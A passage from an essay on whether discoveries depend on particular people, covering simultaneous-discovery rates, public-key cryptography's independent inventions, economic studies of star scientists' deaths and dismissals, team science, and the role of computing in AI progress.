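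The model's most important omission is delay. A second finder who arrives a week later counts the same as one who arrives a century later.

### How often researchers get scooped

Lists of multiples cannot show how common they are, because nobody compiles the ordinary discoveries alongside them. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, collected studies that try to count both in *How common is independent discovery?*

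| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Current projects on which someone had already beaten the scientist, in a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine that more than one paper introduced in the same year, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| US patent applications that led to a formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

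The protein figure is the most reliable. Structural biologists usually deposit a finished model in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had completed closely related work without knowing about each other. The figure for technical terms is probably too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The patent figure comes from 1,329 decisions under an American rule, in force until 2013, that gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant.

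Being scooped can be a common experience even at these rates. In the 1966 survey, 63% of respondents said it had happened to them at least once, which is about what a 2.5% risk per project would produce over 40 projects. But the rates imply a λ far below 1. If 2.9% of the discoveries that people make have more than one finder, λ is about 0.06.

Low rates of simultaneous discovery do not show whether someone else would have made a discovery later. Clancy therefore imagines that a scientist drops a project and that someone else has a constant yearly chance of finishing it.

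| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

If the 2–3% risk covers a two-year project instead of a single year, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%. On these figures, most papers would have no replacement for at least 20 years. But the constant rate is a guess. Later work may make the missing step obvious, or researchers may move on and forget the question.

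Most papers also matter little, and important ones attract more competition. In the protein data, structures that two teams had solved received about 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy uses the 10% rate to illustrate an important idea, and concludes that central ideas are fairly safe from the loss of any one person but minor ones are not. He assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, so his conclusion is plausible but rough. It also applies only to ideas whose importance is visible beforehand. He thinks the ideas most at risk are those that turn out to be important when few people expected it, because hardly anyone is looking for them.

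For the same reason, λ grows with the length of time considered and is not a fixed property of an idea. At 10% a year, it is about 0.1 after one year and 2.1 after twenty.

### What isolated scientists found

Rediscovery is hard to measure directly, because people stop looking for something once they can read about it. The First World War partly removed that problem. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that their topics drifted further apart each year of the war. If discoveries followed a fixed order, the topics should have stayed closer together. But war also changed what governments wanted from their scientists, which may explain some of the drift.

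The Cold War kept scientists apart for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent 20 years asking everyone in America who might know how to solve a certain problem, and then found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. Soviet mathematics had strong schools in areas that Americans had neglected, some built around a few people such as Andrey Kolmogorov. Yet Clancy doubts that the end of this isolation transformed American mathematics, because neither the number of papers nor their citations changed much. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them independently. These events separated whole communities, whereas a scientist's death removes one person and leaves the others in contact.

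### When two findings count as one

The 1922 list makes no distinction between discoveries made decades apart and those made many centuries apart. It credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. It credits the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas to both Immanuel Kant, who published in 1755, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published in 1796. Ogburn and Thomas knew that one person's version was often more complete than the other's, and they considered this their most serious difficulty. Laplace's account, for example, had more scientific detail than Kant's.

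The more broadly an invention is described, the more people can be said to have found it. For the incandescent lamp, the list names three men, with dates of 1838 and 1846, but neither Edison nor Swan. Edison was decades late if the invention is a glowing wire, but to make a lamp that people could buy and use at home, he had to solve several further problems, including how to generate and distribute the current. A historian can therefore turn almost any achievement into a multiple by leaving out enough detail.

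As with the rival reactor designs, the broad idea may be replaceable even when the version that spread was not.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

Ngo once asked which scientific advances would have taken the longest for anyone else to make. He suggested allowing for the pace of science, so that a ten-year lead in the twentieth century would be about as impressive as a fifty-year lead in ancient Greece. In 2024, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a similar question in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. He observed that Wikipedia has a long list of discoveries that several people made independently, but that nobody seemed to have made the opposite list, which would be more useful to researchers who want their work to make a difference. His tentative candidates were Claude Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Louis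 Pasteur's germ theory of disease.

Wentworth was only partly right that the closest work to Shannon's, notably Harry Nyquist's, was about 20 years older and contained none of the core ideas. In 1928 Ralph Hartley had already proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. In his 1948 paper, Shannon gave a formula for the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information and acknowledged that Norbert Wiener and two others had independently developed similar formulas, so the formula was a multiple discovery.

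But Shannon also proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any transmission rate below that limit. Engineers had generally assumed that fewer errors required slower transmission. This theorem has no well-known rival claimant, so it is the better evidence for Wentworth's view. One reply to Wentworth argued more modestly that Shannon opened a field and largely completed it in one go, work that usually takes five to ten people five to twenty years. On that estimate, he mostly accelerated the field, by between a few years and two decades.

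Special relativity is a weaker candidate. Hendrik Lorentz published the full equations in 1904 and Henri Poincaré refined them in 1905, the year of Einstein's paper. Wentworth had recalled a gap of 20 years in which nobody understood the mathematics. Another reply quoted Einstein, who called the theory "ripe for discovery in 1905". He saw his own contribution as realising that the equations concerned space and time in general. Lorentz and Poincaré were close to Einstein's equations but less close to his interpretation, because they kept the ether, the invisible medium that supposedly carried light.

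A better example, according to the same reply, is general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. The theory used mathematics that few physicists knew, and the only people who came close to it were arguably following Einstein's work in progress. The German mathematician David Hilbert reached the final equations at almost the same time in 1915, but Einstein had supplied the physical ideas years earlier. A rival's nearly simultaneous result may therefore be poor evidence that a discoverer was replaceable if the discoverer also started that line of work.

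According to another reply to *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, it is hard to verify that a discovery was highly counterfactual. The clearest evidence that someone was ahead of their time comes from people whose work made little difference. Gregor Mendel clearly was ahead of his time, because he worked out the laws of inheritance in the 1860s and biologists ignored them until several of them found the same laws again in 1900. But since hardly anyone used his work in the meantime, it had little counterfactual impact. When people use a discovery immediately, nobody can observe how long they would have had to wait for someone else to make it.

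Sometimes a separate civilisation provides better evidence. According to an article that another reader quoted, only the Greeks discovered that the Earth is a sphere, in the fourth century BC, and everyone else learned it from them. Jesuit missionaries were still trying to persuade Chinese scholars of this in the sixteenth century. If the article is right, capable astronomers can miss a simple and important fact for nearly two thousand years.

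A long wait for a discovery doesn't show that it was difficult. In 1899, Frank Morley found that if you split each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the pairs of dividing lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ancient geometers could have understood the theorem, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. In its simplest form, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them and keeps secret a second key, the only one that can decrypt those messages. Researchers discovered the method at least twice, in secret at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and openly in the United States.

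| Date | In secret at GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | James Ellis argues that encryption without a shared secret is possible, but has no practical method | |
| November 1973 | Clifford Cocks finds a practical method using large prime numbers | |
| 1974 | Malcolm Williamson finds a related method | Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently devises a way to agree on a key in public |
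| August 1976 | Williamson writes up a simpler way to agree on a key | |
| November 1976 | | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford publish the idea of public keys and the same key agreement method as Williamson's |
| April 1977 | | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT find RSA, a more general version of Cocks's method |
| December 1997 | GCHQ makes its work public | |

Williamson and the Stanford pair both found a method in which two people publicly agree on a prime number p and another number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), which becomes their key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they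 send 8 and 19 and both get 2. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees everything they send has no known practical way to work out the key on an ordinary computer.

Merkle's method was weaker. In one version, the sender transmits a million puzzles, each containing a different key and taking a million steps to solve. The receiver solves one at random and announces the serial number hidden inside it, so the sender knows which key to use. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that number and must solve half of them on average, which takes 500 billion steps. This gives the sender and receiver a real advantage, but their advantage in Diffie and Hellman's method grows much faster as the numbers it uses get longer.

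The general idea clearly didn't depend on any one discoverer, since three groups reached it independently between 1970 and 1975. Cocks also found RSA more than three years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did at MIT. But before 1997, a historian using public records would have concluded that only the MIT team had found it, and might have put it on a list like Wentworth's. If a second discoverer can stay unknown for 20 years, the lack of a known rival is weak evidence that nobody else was close to a discovery, including Shannon's theorem.

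These almost identical discoveries had very different effects. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but as far as outsiders know, neither agency made much use of the idea in the 1970s. Diffie and Hellman published theirs, which prompted the MIT team to look for a working system. A column in Scientific American introduced that system, RSA, to a wide audience in August 1977, and in the 1990s web browsers began using it to protect card numbers and passwords. GCHQ's three discoverers came first and deserve as much credit for ingenuity as the Americans, but the public history of cryptography and the internet would have been almost the same without them.

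The cryptographers at GCHQ could not have replaced the people who published public-key cryptography. If nobody outside GCHQ had found it, the agency would have had good reason to keep it secret. A replacement has to have the same idea and do roughly the same thing with it, and many of the best cryptographers of the time worked for governments that required secrecy.

Without Diffie and Hellman, Merkle would have been the obvious substitute. His professor had shown no interest in his proposal, and a journal that received his paper in 1975 did not publish it until 1978. The world would probably still have got the general idea from him within a few years, though in a weaker form and with less attention. The MIT team started from Diffie and Hellman's paper, so it cannot count as an independent source of the basic idea. Losing any one of the American groups would probably have delayed the method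 by a few years, and the delay would have come well before most people had any use for encryption. If Merkle had been missing as well as Diffie and Hellman, the method might have stayed with intelligence agencies for much longer, and companies might have built online commerce around systems in which a central authority held everyone's keys.

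## What happens when leading scientists die or are expelled

Nobody can rerun the 1970s without Merkle, Diffie and Hellman, but some scientists do die suddenly or get expelled by a government in mid-career. Economists have compared what happened next with what happened around similar scientists who stayed, much as earlier researchers had studied the deaths of company bosses and national leaders. These comparisons are the closest anyone has come to observing what would have happened without a particular person.

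Biographies are much weaker evidence. A biographer usually picks someone who succeeded and can't observe what would have happened without that person. Comparing fields whose leaders left with fields whose leaders stayed doesn't help much, because able people tend to leave when a field runs out of good problems, so the decline may have caused the departure. A sudden death, by contrast, has little to do with the state of the field.

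Even when a scientist dies suddenly, researchers need a comparison group to measure the effect on collaborators, because people's output changes with age anyway. Suppose the collaborators of a scientist who died went from publishing 10 papers a year each to 9, while the collaborators of similar living scientists went from 10 to 9.8 over the same years. The death then explains a gap of 0.8 papers a year, or about 8%. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' output would have changed in the same way without the death. That is more believable if it did so before the death.

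### The collaborators of a dead star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, while still doing research. They belonged to a group of 10,349 scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. The 112 had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these coauthors with coauthors of living stars by age, publication record and history of collaboration. They then counted everyone's papers, giving more weight to those in journals whose articles attract more citations.

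After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%, so the end of joint work explains only part of the loss. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. When the researchers assigned random death dates to the living stars, they found no effect.

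The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, so most of them did not lose a partner in the middle of a project. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether they had lost money or contacts instead. The losses were no larger for coauthors at the same institution, former students, or coauthors of stars with ties to the panels that award government grants, but they were larger for coauthors who worked on the same topics as the star. Coauthors of the most-cited stars lost about 11%, compared with 3% for the rest, a marginally significant difference. The researchers concluded that the stars had mainly supplied ideas, but they called the case circumstantial because they could not test whether stars had also influenced journal editors on their coauthors' behalf.

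The size of the effect that Azoulay and colleagues reported depended on which deaths they counted. In a December 2007 draft, they reported a fall of 8 to 18% after 137 deaths. A year later they reported 5 to 10% after 161 deaths, and the published range is 5 to 8%. They found a lasting loss in every version, so its existence is better established than its size.

A star scientist's own output may also be a poor guide to how much their death will affect colleagues' work. In a 2012 study of immunologists, Alexander Oettl used the acknowledgments in papers to identify scientists who were unusually helpful to others. When a helpful scientist died, the quality of coauthors' work fell, but the quantity did not. The deaths of productive but unhelpful scientists had no such effect.

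### Ordinary inventors are missed too

*Superstar Extinction* predicted that the deaths of ordinary scientists would have much smaller effects, because coauthors of less-cited stars lost little. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) tested something similar for inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*. Using American patent and tax records, they found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These inventors were not stars, and had applied for an average of 2.5 patents each. The researchers matched each one with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors to 13,350 who had shared one with a living counterpart.

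Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Jaravel and colleagues also checked the dead inventor's other colleagues and the co-inventors of the co-inventors, and concluded that the loss was specific to people who had worked directly with the inventor. Those who had worked with the inventor most lost the most. The value of a partnership seemed to grow as two people completed projects together, rather than depend on a good match from the start, so a new partner of equal ability can't immediately replace the old one.

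The tax records do not give causes of death, and some of the inventors may have been ill for years and working less before they died. The researchers partly dealt with this by repeating the analysis without people who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

These results make it harder to use collaborators' losses as evidence for the keystone claim. A keystone individual has to matter far more than a typical participant, and even a typical participant matters quite a lot to a few people. However, the 15% and the 8% are not directly comparable, because much of the inventors' loss consisted of patents they would have shared with the person who died, and their separate work suffered much less.

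### Outsiders move in

A star's coauthors are only a small part of a field, so *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what the field's other researchers did after the star died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists, or "stars," who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the star's last five years, a program searched a medical database for papers on the same subject, using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. The researchers treated each set of related papers as a subfield. The subfields are narrow. One contains 72 papers related to a 1998 article from the biologist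 Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how budding yeast forms spores. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, and excluded the stars' own papers.

After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the earlier papers, so out of every 100 papers, their 11 would fall to about 9 and the others' 89 would rise to about 97. The direct estimate for the total is a rise of 5.2%, which is not clearly different from zero. Other people therefore made up for the collaborators' lost papers, at least in number, and the newcomers' share was still growing five years after the death.

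The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. Their additional papers were also unusually influential:

| Long-run citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
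| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to tell apart from zero.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that stars help their collaborators. A star can make collaborators more productive by giving them ideas, while also deterring outsiders, who see a famous competitor and choose another problem. When the star dies, collaborators no longer get those ideas, and outsiders have one less reason to avoid the problem.

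This could happen without stars blocking anyone. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged grant applications, and another three edited journals. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by 13% if the star had been in the more highly cited half, and by 4% otherwise. Collaborators may also have kept outsiders away after the death. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% when few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not clearly rise when more of them had. Neither pattern proves a cause, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

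The evidence doesn't show that science would do better without its stars. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their extra papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The rise was also greatest where the star's work had been losing momentum, so it is weak evidence about the star's best years. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field, because people make faster progress when they share assumptions and methods. They decline to draw policy conclusions.

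The result only partly supports the ecosystem claim. Other people took over quickly, but they did somewhat different work. Their papers still addressed the subfield's main questions, and a measure of how far they displaced earlier research showed no radical break.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. The mathematics department at Göttingen, one of the best in the world, lost more than half of its professors, while many departments lost nobody. Because the government chose whom to dismiss by their ancestry or politics, not the prospects of their research, the economist Fabian Waldinger could use the departments that lost nobody as a comparison group.

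In a 2010 paper on doctoral students in mathematics, Waldinger found that losing good professors seriously harmed the students' careers. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. Established scientists seemed much less dependent on the people around them. In a 2012 paper on physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no sign that those who kept their posts became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones.

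Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the loss of scientists with the damage Allied bombing did to German and Austrian universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

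Departments suffered for decades, although the remaining scientists did not become less productive. The likely explanation is that departments without a star had trouble hiring replacements of the same standard. Waldinger found that dismissing a star did much more damage than dismissing other scientists, because stars attract other successful scientists. If so, part of a star's value to a university comes from attracting people who would otherwise have gone to another one, and the world as a whole doesn't lose that part when the star is dismissed.

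Dictatorship and war also changed German science in many other ways, some of which may have hit the departments with the most dismissals hardest. And laboratories in the 1930s relied less on expensive equipment than many do today. But a recent war provides similar evidence. According to *War and Science in Ukraine*, the loss of people has reduced Ukrainian research output more than the destruction of buildings has, although 22% of the country's top universities have suffered physical damage.

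### When the scientist stays and the laboratory burns

A new study suggests that losing equipment can do lasting harm to scientists' work, although the bombing results suggest that equipment, unlike people, is replaceable. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) collected about 100 accidents, crimes and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. They compared the 244 scientists who ran those laboratories with 244 similar laboratory heads elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, and their output had not recovered 20 years later.

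The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens or genetically altered animals. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, the university estimated the damage to two laboratories at $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

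Baruffaldi and Gaessler reconcile this with the quick recovery from bombing by noting that Waldinger measured whole departments, which can rebuild and hire new people even if the scientist who lost the collection never catches up. They also found that scientists in older laboratories tended to change topic after a disaster and recover, perhaps because the lost material had kept them on a subject with little left to discover. But these scientists were probably more senior and better connected, which may have helped them recover.

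Tools are part of the ecosystem, so this study examines the reverse of a death, in which the scientist remains but loses some of the ecosystem. It also shows how hard it is to separate the person from the ecosystem, because the tools that mattered most were the ones the scientist had spent years building. If other scientists cannot easily take over such material, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler assume, an equally able successor may still need a decade to catch up.

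### Émigrés and broken links

Many of the scientists whom Germany dismissed went on working abroad, so Germany's loss overstates the world's. In a 2014 study, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger measured the gain to American chemistry. They compared US inventors' patents in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so the researchers also used dismissed chemists' pre-1933 fields to predict where patents would increase, and again found a substantial rise.

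The émigrés attracted new people to their fields but did not make established American inventors in those fields more productive. In the life sciences, by contrast, outsiders arrived after a star had gone. The two findings are compatible if a leading figure draws people into a field that is new to a country but deters them from entering an established one. No study has tested this directly, but it is consistent with the suggestion that gatekeeping does more good in a field's early years. It would also mean that the same person could help a field early in their career and hinder it later.

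The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research as well as from colleagues. Enemy journals arrived late during the war, and a boycott then kept German and Austrian scientists out of many international meetings well into the 1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the two sides' research topics drifted apart. They also compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

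Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. This gives some support to the view that a small share of ideas accounts for a large share of scientific progress. But the scientists behind those ideas were mostly still alive and publishing. Their foreign readers had lost access, which a postal service or a neutral library could have restored.

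### A lasting direction is harder to detect

Close collaborators clearly lose something when a colleague dies, and the losses can be large and long-lasting when a whole network disappears or journals stop arriving. It is a much bigger claim that one person determined where a field ended up or whether its products were safe.

One obstacle is that the more widely a scientist's influence spreads, the less of it shows up in a comparison between close collaborators and everyone else. Suppose a toxicologist persuades every laboratory in the world to stop using a dangerous solvent. Laboratories that worked closely with her stop at the same time as laboratories that never met her, so comparing the two groups shows no effect.

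Averages are also a limitation, because the keystone claim concerns rare people and an average over 452 deaths can easily miss one exceptional case. If 451 of those scientists had no lasting influence on the safety of medicine, but the last would have found a fatal flaw in a common drug, the average number of papers would look almost the same as if none of them had mattered. Looking for the exceptional case afterwards brings back the biographer's problem of choosing people because of what happened.

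The deaths also tend to come late. By 61, most stars have already published the work that made them famous, and their colleagues can go on using it. These studies therefore measure the loss of whatever a star would have done next. They can't measure the effect of losing the same person at 25, because nobody can tell which students who died would have become stars.

Thomas Midgley, who helped invent leaded petrol and CFCs, died in 1944, aged 55. A study like these might have found that his co-inventors at General Motors produced fewer patents afterwards, but it would have found no effect on lead in the air or damage to the ozone layer, because both products had been on sale for years and their manufacturers no longer needed him.

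## How individual contributions depend on and combine with others

Midgley needed General Motors' laboratories and money, and chemists who already knew how to make the compounds he tried. That doesn't show he was replaceable, any more than Watt's need for lathes shows that Watt was. Whether an inventor is replaceable depends partly on whether the people he relies on do the same job as him or the jobs around it.

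### New ideas from old ones

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as making new combinations of things that already exist. The Transformer, which eight Google researchers published in 2017 and which underlies most current language models, is a good example. It relies on attention, a way for a network to weigh how relevant each word is to the others, which Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues had introduced for translation in 2014. It also uses shortcuts between layers, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2015, and a method from Edinburgh for splitting rare words into pieces. The Google team's main contribution was to show that a translation system built on attention could work without the slow word-by-word processing that earlier systems used.

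With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In 1998 the American economist Martin Weitzman concluded that progress may be limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to work through them. This weakens the ecosystem claim, because if the number of researchers also doubles, the average pair gets about half as much attention, and it becomes less likely that somebody else would have tried any particular one.

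Few people may be in a position to combine two techniques. Suppose 1% of a field's 10,000 researchers know one technique well and 1% know another. If knowing one doesn't affect the chance of knowing the other, about one person in the field knows both. That person depends on the people who developed the two techniques, but nobody can replace them until a specialist in one technique meets a specialist in the other.

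In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied which journals 17.9 million papers cited together. Papers that cited mostly familiar pairs of journals, along with a few very unusual pairs, were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. If citations are any guide, a good contribution usually adds a little novelty to conventional work. The ecosystem supplies the conventional work, and a single person may well supply the novelty.

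### Teams and the burden of knowledge

Two specialists who meet can stand in for one person who knows both subjects, which may help explain why research has moved from individuals to teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) draws on 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The trend was as strong there as in the natural sciences, so the cost of big laboratories can't be the whole explanation. Teams' papers typically collected more citations than solo papers, and the gap widened over five decades. Teams now also produce the most-cited work, even in fields where individuals used to.

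These figures compare papers, not people. If a four-author paper gets 20 citations and a solo paper gets 10, the team does better per paper, but each of its members accounts for only 5. Good researchers also attract collaborators, so some of the teams' advantage may come from having better researchers.

Benjamin Jones, one of the three authors, attributes the trend to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but both leave them less able to innovate alone. In a 2009 paper, Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents later, specialising more and working in larger teams. In a 2010 paper, he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their noted work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

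Specialisation makes the lone genius rarer, but it can also make each person harder to replace. Suppose 12 people each know a whole subject. A project that needs all of it can lose any 11 of them and continue. If the subject then splits into six specialities with two people in each, nobody can do the project alone, and each person has only one substitute. The project stops if both people in any speciality leave.

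### Ideas that need computing power

Artificial intelligence researchers depend on computing power more than on any other equipment. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, because of better algorithms, developers in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the computing power they would have needed in 2012 to bring a language model to a given level of performance.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the ideas that made AI more efficient. They took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements and measured how much efficiency it lost. Most of the improvements each accounted for less than a twofold gain, and all of them together for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

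They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. At a low level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave these figures:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
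| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. On this account, two ideas produced most of the gains, but only because companies kept buying more computing power.

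This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than leading models had in 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the estimate stretches across five orders of magnitude. Its author thinks scale matters, but so does better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with models built from the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. But these models were also tiny, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones.

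Laboratories that aren't rich can still contribute ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing the original experiments used for 36 innovations behind two leading open models. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100s, chips that large companies buy by the tens of thousands. The Google team trained every model in its Transformer paper on one machine with eight older chips. Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing that showed which ideas kept working in larger models, so they understate the computing needed for the whole search.

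An idea can therefore be cheap to find and expensive to benefit from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts an extreme version of this in a formula, where C is an AI system's capability, A the quality of the available algorithms and T the computing used for training:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until somebody buys more computing power. A brilliant inventor who arrived too early in such a world would make no difference for years. The inventor might not know the idea was good, because its advantage would hardly show in small tests.

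The same paper suggests another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because their field was scaling up. Barnett similarly thinks researchers short of computing power might turn to ideas that need less of it. If so, resources influence which ideas people look for as well as how useful those ideas are.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best models, the amount of computing explained 80–90% of the differences in performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Know-how mattered more for smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing as others did. Even within a company, models at the 90th percentile used computing 41 times as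 efficiently as those at the 10th.

The 80–90% credited to computing includes anything that people did to make the computing usable, so it is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that individuals drive progress in AI. Large training runs break down in many ways, and Patel and Han argue that preventing this was the main contribution of research on model design. Someone who makes a tenfold larger run possible may add little to measured efficiency, and most of the resulting progress will be counted as an effect of scale.

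Whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing is unclear. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing. If the relevant input is all the computing available for research, the estimate is 2.58, and a laboratory could make up for a shortage by hiring. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. New staff would then spend most of their time waiting for computing.

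### The O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives a simple model of how different people's work combines. The name comes from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and destroyed it, although it had thousands of other components. In the model, a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that it keeps on average after that worker has done one of them. Leaving out capital, and counting a perfect product as 1, expected output is:

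output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose there are five tasks, and an exceptional person raises the quality of one of them from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Quality of each of the other four tasks | Output before | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.590 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.025 |

The person does the same work in both rows and raises output by 80% in both, but the absolute gain is about ten times as large where the colleagues are good. In this model, an exceptional person adds so much because the surroundings are good. Evidence that surroundings matter is therefore not evidence against the importance of exceptional people, although the keystone and ecosystem claims are usually presented as rivals.

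The model also predicts that able people will end up working together. With two projects of two tasks each, and four workers with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 if the two best workers share a project and 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 if they are split up. Firms that already have skilled workers can therefore pay the most for the next one. This fits Waldinger's finding that star scientists attract others. It also makes individual brilliance hard to judge, because the people with the best records usually had the best colleagues too.

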